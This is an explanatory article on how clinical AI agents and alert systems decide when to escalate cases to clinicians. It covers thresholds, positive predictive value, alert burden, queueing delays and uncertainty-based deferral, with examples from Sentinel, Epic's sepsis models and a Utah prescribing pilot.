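# Escalation from clinical AI agents to clinicians: thresholds, alert burden, attention and trust

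## What it means for a clinical AI system to escalate

Escalation means passing a case, a warning or a decision from a clinical AI system to a human clinician. Hospitals, clinics and telehealth companies now use software to monitor vital signs, read records, answer patients' calls and renew prescriptions, and all of these jobs involve cases that the software should not settle by itself. Designers must decide when the software escalates, how often, to whom and with what message. It has to escalate often enough that sick patients are not left waiting, but not so often that it wears out the people who answer.

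An 82-year-old woman took her blood pressure at home, and the cuff transmitted 172/117 with a pulse of 59. A program that receives such a reading can file it, list it for someone to review within two weeks, or have a nurse contact her within the hour. Hers was one of 500 home readings on which Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, tested an AI agent called Sentinel. An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that chooses its own steps, uses tools such as record searches, and can act as well as advise. Three clinicians reviewed her reading, and the majority chose "monitor", meaning a look within 14 days. Sentinel queried her record ten times and, after 162 seconds, rated the reading an emergency, meaning contact within 60 minutes. The record showed heart failure, kidney disease and severe lung disease, a hospital stay for respiratory failure two months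 earlier, and a pulse that had dropped by 52 beats a minute since the previous reading. Two physicians who later regraded the case agreed with "emergency", but they could see Sentinel's reasoning, which may have swayed them.

A reading like this can lead to one of four outcomes. If the system calls a clinician, the escalation is warranted when the patient needs one and needless, or a false positive, when the patient does not. If the system stays silent about a patient who needs a clinician, that is a missed escalation, or false negative. Correct silence, when the patient does not need a clinician and the system does not call one, is usually the most common outcome. Kim and colleagues counted Sentinel's "emergency" and "urgent" ratings (contact within 24 hours) as escalations and took the clinicians' majority vote as the truth. The clinicians reached a majority on 467 readings.

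| | Clinicians' majority: contact the patient within a day | Clinicians' majority: can wait, or no issue |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel escalated | Warranted escalation: 92 | Needless escalation: 52 |
| Sentinel did not escalate | Missed escalation: 12 | Correct silence: 311 |

The woman with the reading of 172/117 is one of the 52 in the "needless" cell, even though both later graders thought that someone should have contacted her within the hour. The four outcomes are rather hard to count because clinicians disagree about which patients needed a clinician. All three reviewers gave the same rating on only 42.8% of the readings. One physician, regrading 20 readings from earlier in the study, matched the original answer on 11. Knowing what later happened to the patients would settle some of these cases, but the study did not follow them. Kim and colleagues work for AnsibleHealth, the company that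 built Sentinel. They ran the agent on past data, so its ratings did not affect anyone's care.

Three measures summarise the four outcomes. Sensitivity is the share of cases needing a clinician that the system escalates. Specificity is the share of the other cases that it leaves alone. Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of escalations that were warranted. Clinicians notice PPV most directly because they see only the cases that the system escalates. All three measures depend on the threshold, which is the level of risk, severity or uncertainty at which the system escalates. A lower threshold catches more cases needing a clinician but also produces more needless escalations.

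### Alerts, recommendations, deferrals and escalation of care

An alert, a message that tells a clinician of a possible problem, is only one form of escalation. AJMC (2026) describes a phone agent named Kathy that answers patients' calls when staff are busy. When the caller in a live demonstration mentioned vomiting, Kathy immediately transferred the call to a nurse. The nurse got a patient on the line instead of a warning message to read or dismiss.

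A recommendation proposes what to do. Dinc and Ardic's *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* describes the distinction between recommending and executing as critical, and calls for explicit clinician approval before an agent takes any high-impact action. Doctronic's agent in Utah, which has handled renewals of prescriptions for chronic conditions in a state-approved pilot since January 2026, both recommends and escalates. Over the first five months, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, it recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as a need for new laboratory work. Physicians were still reviewing every case at that stage, but the escalated cases came without a proposed answer, so the physician had to supply one.

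Deferral is an AI system's choice to leave a decision to a human. It is the part of an escalation that happens inside the software, and it can happen without the rest. If an agent declines to renew a prescription and nobody picks up the request, the agent has deferred but no escalation has taken place, and the patient runs out of tablets. Escalation can also happen without deferral. Financial Express' *Making every minute count* reports that software at Medanta, an Indian hospital group, reads stroke patients' scans, flags a suspected blockage in a large vessel and alerts the neurologist, the neurointerventionist and the neurosurgeon. The software was never responsible for deciding whether to operate, so it had no decision to defer.

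Escalation by an AI system differs from what hospital staff call "escalation of care", which means moving a patient to a higher level of treatment, for instance from a general ward to intensive care. An AI system's escalation may lead to such a move, but it may also end with a nurse phoning the patient, learning that they had just climbed the stairs, and asking for a second reading.

### From detection to action

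Six things must happen before an escalation helps a patient. The system must detect the problem, and its rules or reasoning must lead it to escalate. The message must then reach someone, who must notice it, believe it and act on it. Some cases are lost at each step, so a system's sensitivity in a test is an upper limit on how often it can help.

A clinical AI system can't detect a reason to escalate if it can't see the relevant data. Doctronic's agent can renew some medicines that require blood tests for safe use, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, but researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine found nothing in public materials to show that it can see a patient's laboratory results. They concluded that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," as quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Detecting something and deciding to escalate it are separate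 steps. Under its instructions, Sentinel should not escalate merely because a patient has many illnesses or has had no recent contact with a clinician, so it can find these facts in a record and be right not to escalate.

Even when an alert reaches a clinician and is noticed, it can interrupt another patient's care. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park (2026) follow a fictional nurse whose shift is a composite of real nurses' experiences. While she is checking on a patient in Room 403, a virtual nurse, whose name and location she never learns, alerts her to go and look at a patient at risk of falling in Room 412. Whether a clinician believes an alert depends partly on how useful earlier ones were. Kim and colleagues argue that an alert reading "BP > 140" for a patient whose blood pressure is always high gives the clinician no new information and erodes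 trust.

Randomised trials provide some evidence about the last link, action, though all of them predate AI agents. In Tele-HF, a trial of daily telephone monitoring for people with heart failure, the average patient set off 35 alerts over six months that required staff to make contact, but the trial had no specified procedure for responding to them. Readmissions and deaths did not fall significantly. In TIM-HF2, the data went to a telemedical centre where physicians were on duty around the clock and could change a patient's medication themselves. Deaths from all causes fell by 30% (95% confidence interval 4% to 50%), but the benefit disappeared within a year of the service stopping. Kim and colleagues, who summarise both trials, take the contrast as evidence that monitoring works when somebody responds. That reading is reasonable, but TIM-HF2 also selected its patients more narrowly, so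 the response may not explain the whole difference. BEAT-HF, another failed trial, suggests a problem at the first link, because its investigators doubted that changes in daily weight and symptoms give adequate warning that heart failure is about to worsen.

### What silence means

Clinicians spend far more time with a system that isn't escalating than with one that is. How the system divides the work with clinicians determines what they can infer when it doesn't escalate. Most systems in use divide the work in one of three ways.

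Risk scores are the oldest of these systems. A program calculates a score from vital signs or test results and sends an alert when the score crosses a cut-off. Apollo Hospitals in India uses early warning systems of this kind to alert doctors to signs of deterioration. Staff continue their usual rounds and observations when there is no alert, because the hospital has not delegated any of its monitoring to the program. The lack of an alert means only that the score stayed below the cut-off, which can be very little reassurance. For comparison, Kim and colleagues ran a rule of this kind on their readings, comparing each value with the patient's own previous 30 days. The rule gave no alert for 85 of the 104 readings that clinicians wanted someone to act on within a day, because values that had been bad for weeks counted as normal.

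With language-model tools that check a clinician's work, the clinician acts first. The clinician makes a diagnosis or writes a prescription, and the tool reads it and comments if it finds a fault. AI Consult, used in Kenyan clinics, is one example. Because the tool's silence follows a decision, the clinician can easily take it for agreement, when the tool may have lacked a fact that would have changed its output. The patient has still had a clinician's attention, so a missed escalation leaves them roughly where they would have been without the tool, unless the clinician has become less careful because they expect a second check.

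When an agent acts alone unless it escalates, a missed escalation leaves the patient with no clinician at all, whereas a hospital patient whose risk score fails to prompt a warning is already receiving care. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) describes the intended design of the Doctronic pilot, in which the AI sends a prescription directly to the pharmacy if it determines that a refill is appropriate, and a doctor is involved only when the AI escalates. If it doesn't escalate, no clinician looks at the case, and none may know that the patient asked for a refill.

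Missed escalations go uncounted unless someone reviews the cases that the agent did not escalate. The physicians who reviewed Doctronic's early cases wanted more information, such as confirmatory laboratory results, in 9% of those where the agent had recommended renewal. They could identify these cases only because they were reviewing ones that the agent had not escalated. According to Nonalgorithmic, the pilot's design has physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards, and then the agent works by itself. The software can be the same after that point, but physicians no longer routinely review the cases it doesn't escalate, so missed escalations are less likely to be found unless someone keeps auditing a sample.

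### From bedside alarms to agents

Machines have alerted clinicians for decades. Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a heart rate or oxygen level crosses a set limit, and most of these alarms turn out not to matter. Kim and colleagues cite a 2010 study of intensive care in which only 15% of alarms were clinically relevant. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned in 2013 of alarm-related events, including patient deaths. Electronic prescribing later added pop-up warnings about allergies and drug interactions. Like most early decision support, these warnings followed fixed if-then rules written by experts. Clinicians learned to override them, that is, to dismiss them without following their advice. Kim and colleagues give override rates of 37.9% to 59.6% for alerts from home monitoring and decision support, though an override may be correct. Because these figures concern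 alerts based on rules and thresholds, they are some evidence of how clinicians respond to alerts but not direct evidence about AI agents.

Machine learning then replaced many of the hand-written rules with risk scores, which predicted better but, in Dinc and Ardic's account, remained reactive because they only produced a number and the reader had to do the rest. Language models made it possible to look into a case before calling anyone. In the sepsis system COMPOSER-LLM, for example, a language model searches the patient's record when the risk score is uncertain, which substantially reduced false alarms. Agents can also act. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) defines a clinical agent by its continuing pursuit of a goal under explicit limits, and lists escalating a case to a clinician among its possible actions, along with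 triaging messages, drafting documentation and coordinating referrals. An agent therefore has to choose between calling a human and handling the matter alone, whereas a bedside alarm can only call.

In late 2026, clinical agents are not routine in American medicine, although other uses of AI are. HIT Consultant (2026) reports an American Medical Association survey of 1,692 doctors in which 81% used AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023. Among health systems, the most common use was note-taking, at 68%, which seldom raises the question of escalation because it gives a clinician a draft to correct. Agents have spread mainly in administration. Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, told Becker's Hospital Review that an agent had triaged more than 150,000 IT incidents in five months. In the same article, an executive at Northwestern Medicine said high-stakes clinical work was "still in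 the first inning", and Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. In October, its digital chief was among the technology leaders who named AI uses they still would not deploy in *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026). In a Deloitte survey, 61% of health care executives were building agents or had secured budgets for them, which is better evidence of intentions than of use in patient care.

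Clinical agents are in use, but only in some places. HonorHealth, in Arizona, has used them for follow-up after discharge and for testing before surgery, but has not yet extended them to other departments. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reported on 3 December that the institute is extending a voice agent on that line to all eight of its sites, after a pilot that cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. That saves nurses a lot of time if the diverted calls did not need a nurse, but we cannot tell from the percentage alone whether they did. Numbers are still small in Utah, where patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In a November review of research on clinical agents, Ardic (2026) found mostly technical validation, proofs of concept and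 conceptual frameworks, and relatively few prospective studies of agents in routine care.

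## How a threshold turns errors into workload

Clinicians who answer escalations need to know how many will come and how many of those will matter. Both numbers depend on the system's sensitivity and specificity, and also on prevalence, the share of cases that need a clinician. Out of all cases, warranted escalations make up sensitivity × prevalence, and needless ones make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). PPV is the first of these divided by the sum of both:

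PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Sentinel, the agent that rates home readings, escalated 92 of the 104 readings that most of the clinicians wanted someone to act on within a day, a sensitivity of 88.5%. It left alone 311 of the other 363, a specificity of 85.7%, and escalated the remaining 52. In total, it escalated 144 of 467 readings (31%), with a positive predictive value of 64%. Prevalence was high, at 22%.

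Now suppose that Sentinel, unchanged, watches healthier patients, and only 2% of their readings need action. Out of 1,000 readings, 20 need a clinician, and Sentinel catches about 18 of them. It also escalates about 140 of the other 980 needlessly. Staff get roughly half as many calls as before, 158 per 1,000 readings instead of 308, but the PPV is about 11%, which means that eight in nine calls are needless.

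This calculation assumes that specificity stays the same when the patients change, which may not be true. Kim and colleagues also ran Sentinel five times on each of 100 readings drawn at random from the company's database, and it escalated in 10.4% of those runs. At a specificity of 85.7%, it should have escalated in at least 14.3% of runs, even if every patient was well. Specificity was probably higher in the random draw, perhaps because stable patients are less likely to trigger needless escalations, although with only 100 readings the gap could be due to chance. The PPV of 11% may therefore be too low, but even with a specificity of 95%, the PPV at 2% prevalence would be only about 27%.

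### Sentinel against fixed rules and clinicians

Kim and colleagues compared Sentinel with fixed rules of the kind that many monitoring programmes use, such as flagging a systolic blood pressure above 140 or a weight gain of more than a kilogram in a day. The rules caught 102 of the 104 readings that needed action, ten more than Sentinel did, but they flagged 250 of all 467 readings (53.5%), for a PPV of 40.8%. At 2% prevalence they would flag about 42% of all readings, with a PPV below 5%. The comparison is slightly unfair to fixed rules, because this set combined more than twenty of them and took the most severe result, and a programme with fewer rules would flag fewer readings.

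The fixed rules also put all 24 emergencies in the same "urgent" group as 226 other readings, so a nurse working through the list could not tell which patients to phone first. Sentinel gave 23 of the 24 its top rating, "emergency", but it gave that rating to 56 readings in all, so the rating's PPV was only 41%. A system with several levels of urgency has a threshold and a PPV for each, and the PPV of the top level matters most to whoever has to drop other work within the hour.

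Three physicians and three nurse practitioners took part in the comparison with Sentinel, and three of the six rated each reading. Kim and colleagues tested each clinician against the other two reviewers, leaving out readings on which those two disagreed, and then tested Sentinel against the same pairs. Sentinel caught 90.9% of the readings that needed action, and the clinicians together caught 69.5%. For emergencies, the figures were 97.5% and 60.0%. According to the paper's abstract, the agent beat every individual clinician on both measures, but one nurse practitioner caught 20 of 21 readings that needed action, or 95%. That clinician also rated a third of readings too high and labelled only one of eight emergencies correctly. The emergency figures rest on small numbers. Each clinician was tested on between five and nine emergencies, and the 40 in Sentinel's pooled result come from 24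 readings, some counted more than once.

The clinicians also disagreed widely about how readily to escalate. The share of readings each called an emergency ranged from 0.8% to 16%, so an agent tuned to suit one clinician would escalate too often or too rarely for another. They spent a median of 7 to 28 seconds on a prepared summary, while Sentinel spent about a minute and a half searching the record. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in tasks may explain some of the performance gap.

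Sentinel rated 105 readings higher than the clinicians' majority did, and two physicians regraded the 17 where the gap was at least two levels. Working separately, one physician agreed with the majority in two cases and the other in one. After discussion, they agreed with it in none, judging Sentinel's level justified in 11 cases and choosing a level between the majority's and Sentinel's in the other six. All 17 are among the 52 escalations that the study had counted as needless. If the 11 justified ones count as warranted instead, the PPV rises from 64% to 72%. This correction is one-sided, though, because Kim and colleagues report no similar regrading of the 38 readings that Sentinel rated lower than the majority, which could have counted against it. The physicians could also see Sentinel's reasoning and the original votes when they regraded.

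The choice of reference standard changes the result even more. When Kim and colleagues used the highest of the three reviewers' ratings as the reference standard, sensitivity fell to 80% and specificity rose to 92%, which implies a PPV of 84%. The agent's output is the same in both analyses, but the PPV depends on whether one clinician or two must want action for an escalation to count as warranted.

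These results come from one company's patients on a single weekday, with one language model, and the six clinicians whose votes defined the correct answers are all co-authors of the paper. The results are good evidence that an agent that reads the record can filter readings better than cut-offs on single values, but much weaker evidence of what the PPV would be at another clinic, where the patients and reviewers would be different.

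### What each kind of error costs

Designers can derive a threshold from the costs of the two errors. Let C be the cost of a needless escalation, M the cost of a missed one, and p the probability that a case needs a clinician. Escalating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because it is a mistake only if the patient is fine. Silence has an expected cost of p × M. The system should escalate when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

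p > C / (C + M)

If missing a case is 19 times as bad as a needless call, the threshold is a probability of 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. Calls for cases right at the threshold will be needless 19 times in 20. The positive predictive value (PPV) of all escalations together will be higher than 5%, because many cases are well above the threshold, but a hospital that sets this ratio has still accepted many needless calls. A low PPV can therefore result from the choice of ratio even when the software is good.

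Kim and colleagues describe Sentinel as having the best balance of sensitivity and specificity among the systems they compared. Which balance is best depends on the ratio of M to C, or how many times worse a missed case is than a needless escalation. On the 467 readings, the fixed rules made 96 more needless escalations than Sentinel and missed ten fewer cases, so they do less total harm if a missed case is more than 9.6 times as bad as a needless escalation. At a ratio of 19, the fixed rules' errors add up to 186 units and Sentinel's to 280, where one unit is the harm from one needless escalation. At 2% prevalence, the break-even ratio rises to about 135 because there are fewer cases to catch and more healthy readings to flag. A clinic with very sick patients and plenty of nurses could reasonably prefer the fixed rules, at least if it had some other way of picking out the emergencies.

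Nobody knows C and M precisely. C includes the minutes a nurse spends on the call, the interruption, any unnecessary tests, and the loss of responsiveness that too many calls may cause. M depends on who else is watching, so it is usually higher for a patient at home than for one on a ward. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (2026), a systematic review of AI in emergency care, modelled scenarios in which AI-assisted triage led to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits, but 45 to 120 more needless escalations. Even the least favourable pairing, 12 and 120, comes to ten needless escalations for each miss avoided, which is worthwhile if M is 19 times C. These figures are projections from assumed prevalence and accuracy, and no hospital has observed them.

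The rule also requires p to be a calibrated probability, meaning that about five in a hundred patients given a 5% probability should turn out to need a clinician. If only one in a hundred does, a hospital that thinks it is accepting 19 needless calls per catch at the threshold is actually accepting 99. If 15 in a hundred do, the software fails to call a clinician for patients with nearly a 15% chance of needing one, as though a miss were less than six times as bad as a needless call. A score can rank patients perfectly and still be miscalibrated, because halving every probability leaves the order unchanged.

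Sentinel outputs one of four levels instead of a probability, so its operators can't set a cut-off of 5%. Part of its threshold is a sentence in its instructions: "If immediate safety risk is uncertain but possible, choose EMERGENCY." How much risk counts as "possible" depends on the language model. Such agents may also be unable to estimate their own uncertainty well enough to supply a usable p. A system can also lose its calibration after it goes into use. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models this as "reliability drift", in which the data change and the same score comes to mean a higher risk of error.

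### Choosing a model and choosing a threshold

Moving a threshold trades missed cases for false alarms, or the reverse, whereas a better model can reduce both. The clearest comparison comes from hospital early warning scores, which predate AI agents. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 admissions at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System. In 4.6% of admissions, the patient moved from a ward to intensive care or died on the ward. Three of the scores use AI: eCART, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes from Epic, a supplier of electronic records to many American hospitals. The other three, including the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), add up points for abnormal vital signs and can be calculated by hand.

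The table shows three of the six scores, each at a lower and a higher cut-off. The last column is the number of patients caught divided by the number of patients with alerts.

| Score and cut-off | Admissions with an alert | Deteriorating patients caught | Alerted patients who deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART, 94 | 20.3% | 83.8% | 19% |
| eCART, 97 | 12.9% | 76.1% | 27% |
| NEWS, 5 | 31.8% | 84.2% | 12% |
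| NEWS, 7 | 14.2% | 67.3% | 22% |
| Epic Deterioration Index, 41 | 33.5% | 82.0% | 11% |
| Epic Deterioration Index, 54 | 10.5% | 53.7% | 24% |

Because eCART is the better model, replacing NEWS at a cut-off of 5 with eCART at 94 would have spared staff alerts on 41,540 patients while missing only 66 more of the 16,693 deteriorations. Raising eCART's cut-off from 94 to 97 would have spared alerts on another 27,079 patients but missed 1,278 more deteriorations. About 20 patients would avoid a needless alert for each additional deterioration missed, so a hospital that put the ratio of M to C at 19 would be close to indifferent between the two cut-offs. The higher cut-off also shortens the median time from first alert to deterioration from 22 hours to 11.

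NEWS, which does not use AI, ranked patients by risk better than Epic's AI index did. The standard measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing. eCART reached 0.895, NEWS 0.829 and the Epic index 0.808. Edelson and Churpek hold a patent on eCART and receive royalties from it. Staff could see the Epic index as they worked, whereas the team calculated eCART and NEWS afterwards, so clinicians' reactions to the Epic index could have distorted the comparison. The results were similar at hospitals with and without mobile alerts, which makes this less likely.

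An earlier argument over Epic's sepsis model shows how people can confuse a weak model with a badly chosen threshold. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when University of Michigan researchers published an outside test of it in 2021. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model set off alerts on 18% of hospitalised patients and still missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Since 7% of hospitalisations involved sepsis, only about one alerted patient in eight had it. Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to screen widely, and that a higher one would suit attending physicians and nurses.

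Epic was right that different recipients need different thresholds. A needless call disrupts a team whose whole job is to assess deteriorating patients less than it disrupts a nurse in the middle of a medication round, so C is lower for the team. But a higher threshold could not have addressed the other half of the criticism, because it would have reduced the number of patients caught as well as the number of alerts, and the model was already catching only a third. Its AUROC at Michigan was 0.63, which means it ranked patients too poorly for any threshold to perform well there.

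Part of the dispute concerned what counts as sepsis and when it begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, but considered its definition of sepsis, which was based on billing codes, imprecise and not clinically meaningful. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs for the same model at other hospitals ranging from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

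Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, and it beat the first version at all four. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, PPV ranged from 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. But that threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, even though each site had first tuned the model on its own patients. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

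Prevalence affected PPV here too. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth in Cleveland (AUROC 0.92), but its PPV there was 20%. At Oregon Health & Science University, the PPV was 26% despite a lower AUROC of 0.85, because sepsis was more than three times as common among the patients tested.

The PPV is also lower when it is calculated per score instead of per patient. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient can cross the threshold many times. At Michigan, 13% of the patients who ever crossed it had sepsis, but only 3% of the scores above it came within 12 hours of sepsis. Across the four systems, staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began in the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cut the volume substantially, though it could not make the remaining alerts more accurate. A vendor's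 PPV per patient can therefore be four times as high as a nurse's impression of the alerts' accuracy, even when both are correct.

### When reviewers fall behind

Escalations wait in line for a limited number of people, so a needless call can delay other cases as well as use up a few minutes of a reviewer's time. The cost rule above leaves out this delay because it treats C as fixed. For example, one reviewer might clear ten cases an hour on average. In the simplest model from queueing theory, where cases arrive at random and vary in length, the average time from arrival to completion is one hour divided by the reviewer's spare capacity in cases per hour. With eight arrivals an hour, the spare capacity is two cases an hour, so a case takes 30 minutes on average. With 9.5 arrivals, the spare capacity is half a case an hour, and the average rises to two hours. With ten or more, the line grows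 without limit.

A fairly small change in the threshold can produce that jump. Suppose a monitoring programme receives 26 readings an hour. If it escalates 31% of them, as Sentinel did in the study, the reviewer gets about eight an hour. At 37%, the reviewer gets about 9.5 and patients wait four times as long. The fixed rules would send 14 an hour, and the reviewer would never catch up. In the model, if the reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, about 14% of emergencies that need attention within 60 minutes are dealt with late at eight cases an hour, and 61% at 9.5. Taking emergencies first would protect those patients but make the others wait longer.

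*Queue & AI* (2026) shows formally that adding an AI system to an overloaded service helps only if it reduces the total demand for human attention below what staff can supply. This demand depends on the average human time per case, including time spent dealing with AI outputs that fail. If the reviewer above needs nine minutes per case instead of six because the agent's explanations are long, capacity drops from ten cases an hour to fewer than seven, which is too few for eight arrivals an hour. Waiting times also depend on how much review times vary. With eight arrivals an hour and an average review time of six minutes, a case waits 24 minutes on average before review begins, but it would wait only 12 if every review took exactly six minutes.

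Each additional escalation also delays everyone behind it. In the simple model, one more case adds about 2.5 hours of waiting, summed over all patients in the line, when eight cases arrive an hour, and about 40 hours when 9.5 arrive. The added case does harm by using expert time that other cases need. Wang and Rachev call this harm the "shadow price of capacity" and argue that earlier research on deferral wrongly treated it as constant, when it changes with the backlog. In their model, software gives each arriving task a risk score and then either settles the task itself or sends it to the experts' queue. They proved that the best threshold for sending a task to the experts rises as the queue lengthens.

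Suppose that an escalation adds one unit of burden in staff time and delay, and that a warranted one prevents 20 units of harm. The threshold is then 1/20, or 5%. If a backlog triples the burden of an escalation, the threshold rises to 3/20, or 15%. The agent would then no longer escalate a patient with a 10% chance of needing a clinician, though it would have done so without the backlog.

That policy minimises total expected harm with the staff available, but it would be hard to defend to the patient who rang in the afternoon. It also makes understaffing less visible, because the queue stays short while missed cases accumulate unnoticed. A hospital can also use the same price to estimate what an extra reviewer would be worth, and hire one. Wang and Rachev's results give some support to that use. When the software becomes less reliable, the best threshold falls, so more cases go to humans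 just when there are more errors to catch. If arrivals and drift are together high enough, no threshold can keep errors within the safety standard without the queue growing endlessly, and only more capacity or better software will help.

Their controller is given the software's reliability at every moment, but in practice it would have to learn this. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies how. The system receives a language model's answer with a confidence level, such as how many of several attempts agreed. It defers to an expert when the expected harm from a wrong answer exceeds the burden of expert review plus the future delay that one more case will cause. It gets feedback only on the cases it defers, and only after an expert has reviewed them. If it overestimates the model's accuracy on some kind of case, it will therefore stop deferring those cases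 and lose the feedback that could correct the estimate. The proposed algorithm, KL-PBD, guards against this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy, so it defers more at first and less as evidence accumulates.

Saketos and colleagues tested the algorithm on mathematics problems and on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions. Taking the queue into account made no difference when experts answered each question before the next arrived, but it mattered a great deal when they were slower. However, they assume that experts are always right and that the penalty for waiting is the same in every round. A patient with sepsis gets worse while waiting, so a clinical version would need a penalty that depends on the illness.

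Limited capacity changes which cases to escalate as well as how many. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, proved that when each human or AI can take only a set share of the cases, the best policy gives each case to whoever has the highest expected accuracy on it, after subtracting a penalty for using that party's time. A low-confidence case is therefore not automatically a good one to escalate. If the software is 60% accurate on an ambiguous scan and the radiologist is 62% accurate, the radiologist's time is better used on a scan where the software is 80% accurate and the radiologist is 95% accurate. The method estimates the penalty by keeping a running count of how far each party has exceeded its share. This controls each party's average workload over the long run, so it would not by itself prevent overload on a particular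 afternoon.

A service can also shorten the queue by having the software do more work before it calls anyone. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) treats spending on a chatbot as adjustable, along with the human queue, so a service can spend more on automation now to reduce the work that reaches people later. Sentinel already spends about 26 cents on a reading it dismisses and 47 cents on one it classifies as an emergency. If another search of the record could settle a doubtful reading, it would add a few cents, often less than the cost of six minutes of a nurse's time, and the patient would not have to wait for the answer.

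## How an agent decides that a case is beyond it

A case has to be marked as doubtful before an agent can search the record again or call a clinician about it. Developers have tried several methods of marking cases, and these methods work on different patients, partly because a case can be hard for two distinct reasons.

Some cases are ambiguous. A hot, swollen joint may be gout or an infection that can destroy the joint, and a patient's description often fits both. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Training an agent on more such descriptions does not reduce it, but a new fact about the patient can, such as the result of a test on fluid from the joint. Clinicians face this uncertainty too. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 112 written psychiatric cases, and their ratings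 for 48 of them straddled two neighbouring levels of urgency.

Other cases are hard because the system has seen too few like them. This is called epistemic uncertainty. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) asked a language model to predict which anti-seizure medicines doctors in Uganda had prescribed for children. Neurologists who reviewed the model's reasoning found that its errors followed Western prescribing habits. After the system learned from 50 local patients, one of its three suggestions was right in 90% of first visits where the doctor had chosen a single drug, up from 44%. The cases were as ambiguous as before, so the system had lacked information about Ugandan practice.

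The distinction affects how much a clinician can help. A clinician who gets the same description of the swollen joint may not be able to judge it any better than the agent until someone examines the patient, whereas a Ugandan neurologist could often correct the prescription at once.

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model that checks directly for unfamiliar patients. It compares each patient's data with stored examples from people with and without sepsis. If the data resemble neither group closely enough, it outputs "indeterminate" instead of a risk score. This happened in about 20% of the time windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with it. COMPOSER produced 77% to 85% fewer false alarms than simpler models. But Shashikumar and colleagues concede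 that it is unclear how staff should treat an "indeterminate" patient differently from a low-risk one. Unless a hospital requires someone to review these patients, the label prevents an alarm without escalating the case to anyone.

### Red flags and confidence cut-offs

The simplest mechanism is a list of red flags that always trigger a call to a clinician, whatever the model's output. *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents* (Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2026) uses typical cut-offs for a surgical ward: a mean arterial pressure below 75 mmHg, an oxygen saturation below 94%, more than 22 breaths a minute, or a temperature of at least 38.3°C. Such rules give the same result every time, and a hospital can check them line by line before using them. But they catch only the signs someone thought to list, and they treat an oxygen saturation of 94% the same as one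 of 99%. Rules that search written messages for phrases such as "chest pain" can also miss a patient who describes it in other words, for example by writing that an elephant is sitting on his chest.

With a confidence cut-off, the model gives an answer and a level of confidence, and the system calls a clinician when the confidence is below the cut-off. Because this does not depend on a list of cases, it can catch difficult ones that nobody anticipated, provided that confidence is lower when the answer is wrong.

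In the psychiatric test, Weilnhammer and colleagues gave 15 general-purpose chatbots messages based on the 112 cases, and each chatbot chose one of four levels of urgency and rated its own confidence. The chatbots rated their confidence "high" in 95.6% of 1,665 answers, including all 23 in which they rated an emergency as less urgent than it was. If a service had sent every answer with confidence below "high" to a psychiatrist, it would have sent about 73 answers and none of those 23. The only stricter threshold would have sent every answer.

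A finer scale does not solve the problem of confident errors. A cut-off of 97% or lower does not catch an error made with 97% confidence. A cut-off of 98% does, but it also sends the clinician every correct answer with confidence below 98%. If wrong answers have the same spread of confidence as right ones, moving the cut-off changes how many cases the clinician sees but not the error rate among the rest.

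### Agreement across repeated runs

A system can run the model several times and count how often the answers agree, instead of asking it for a confidence rating. A model that switches between recommending two drugs from one run to the next probably has no firm basis for either.

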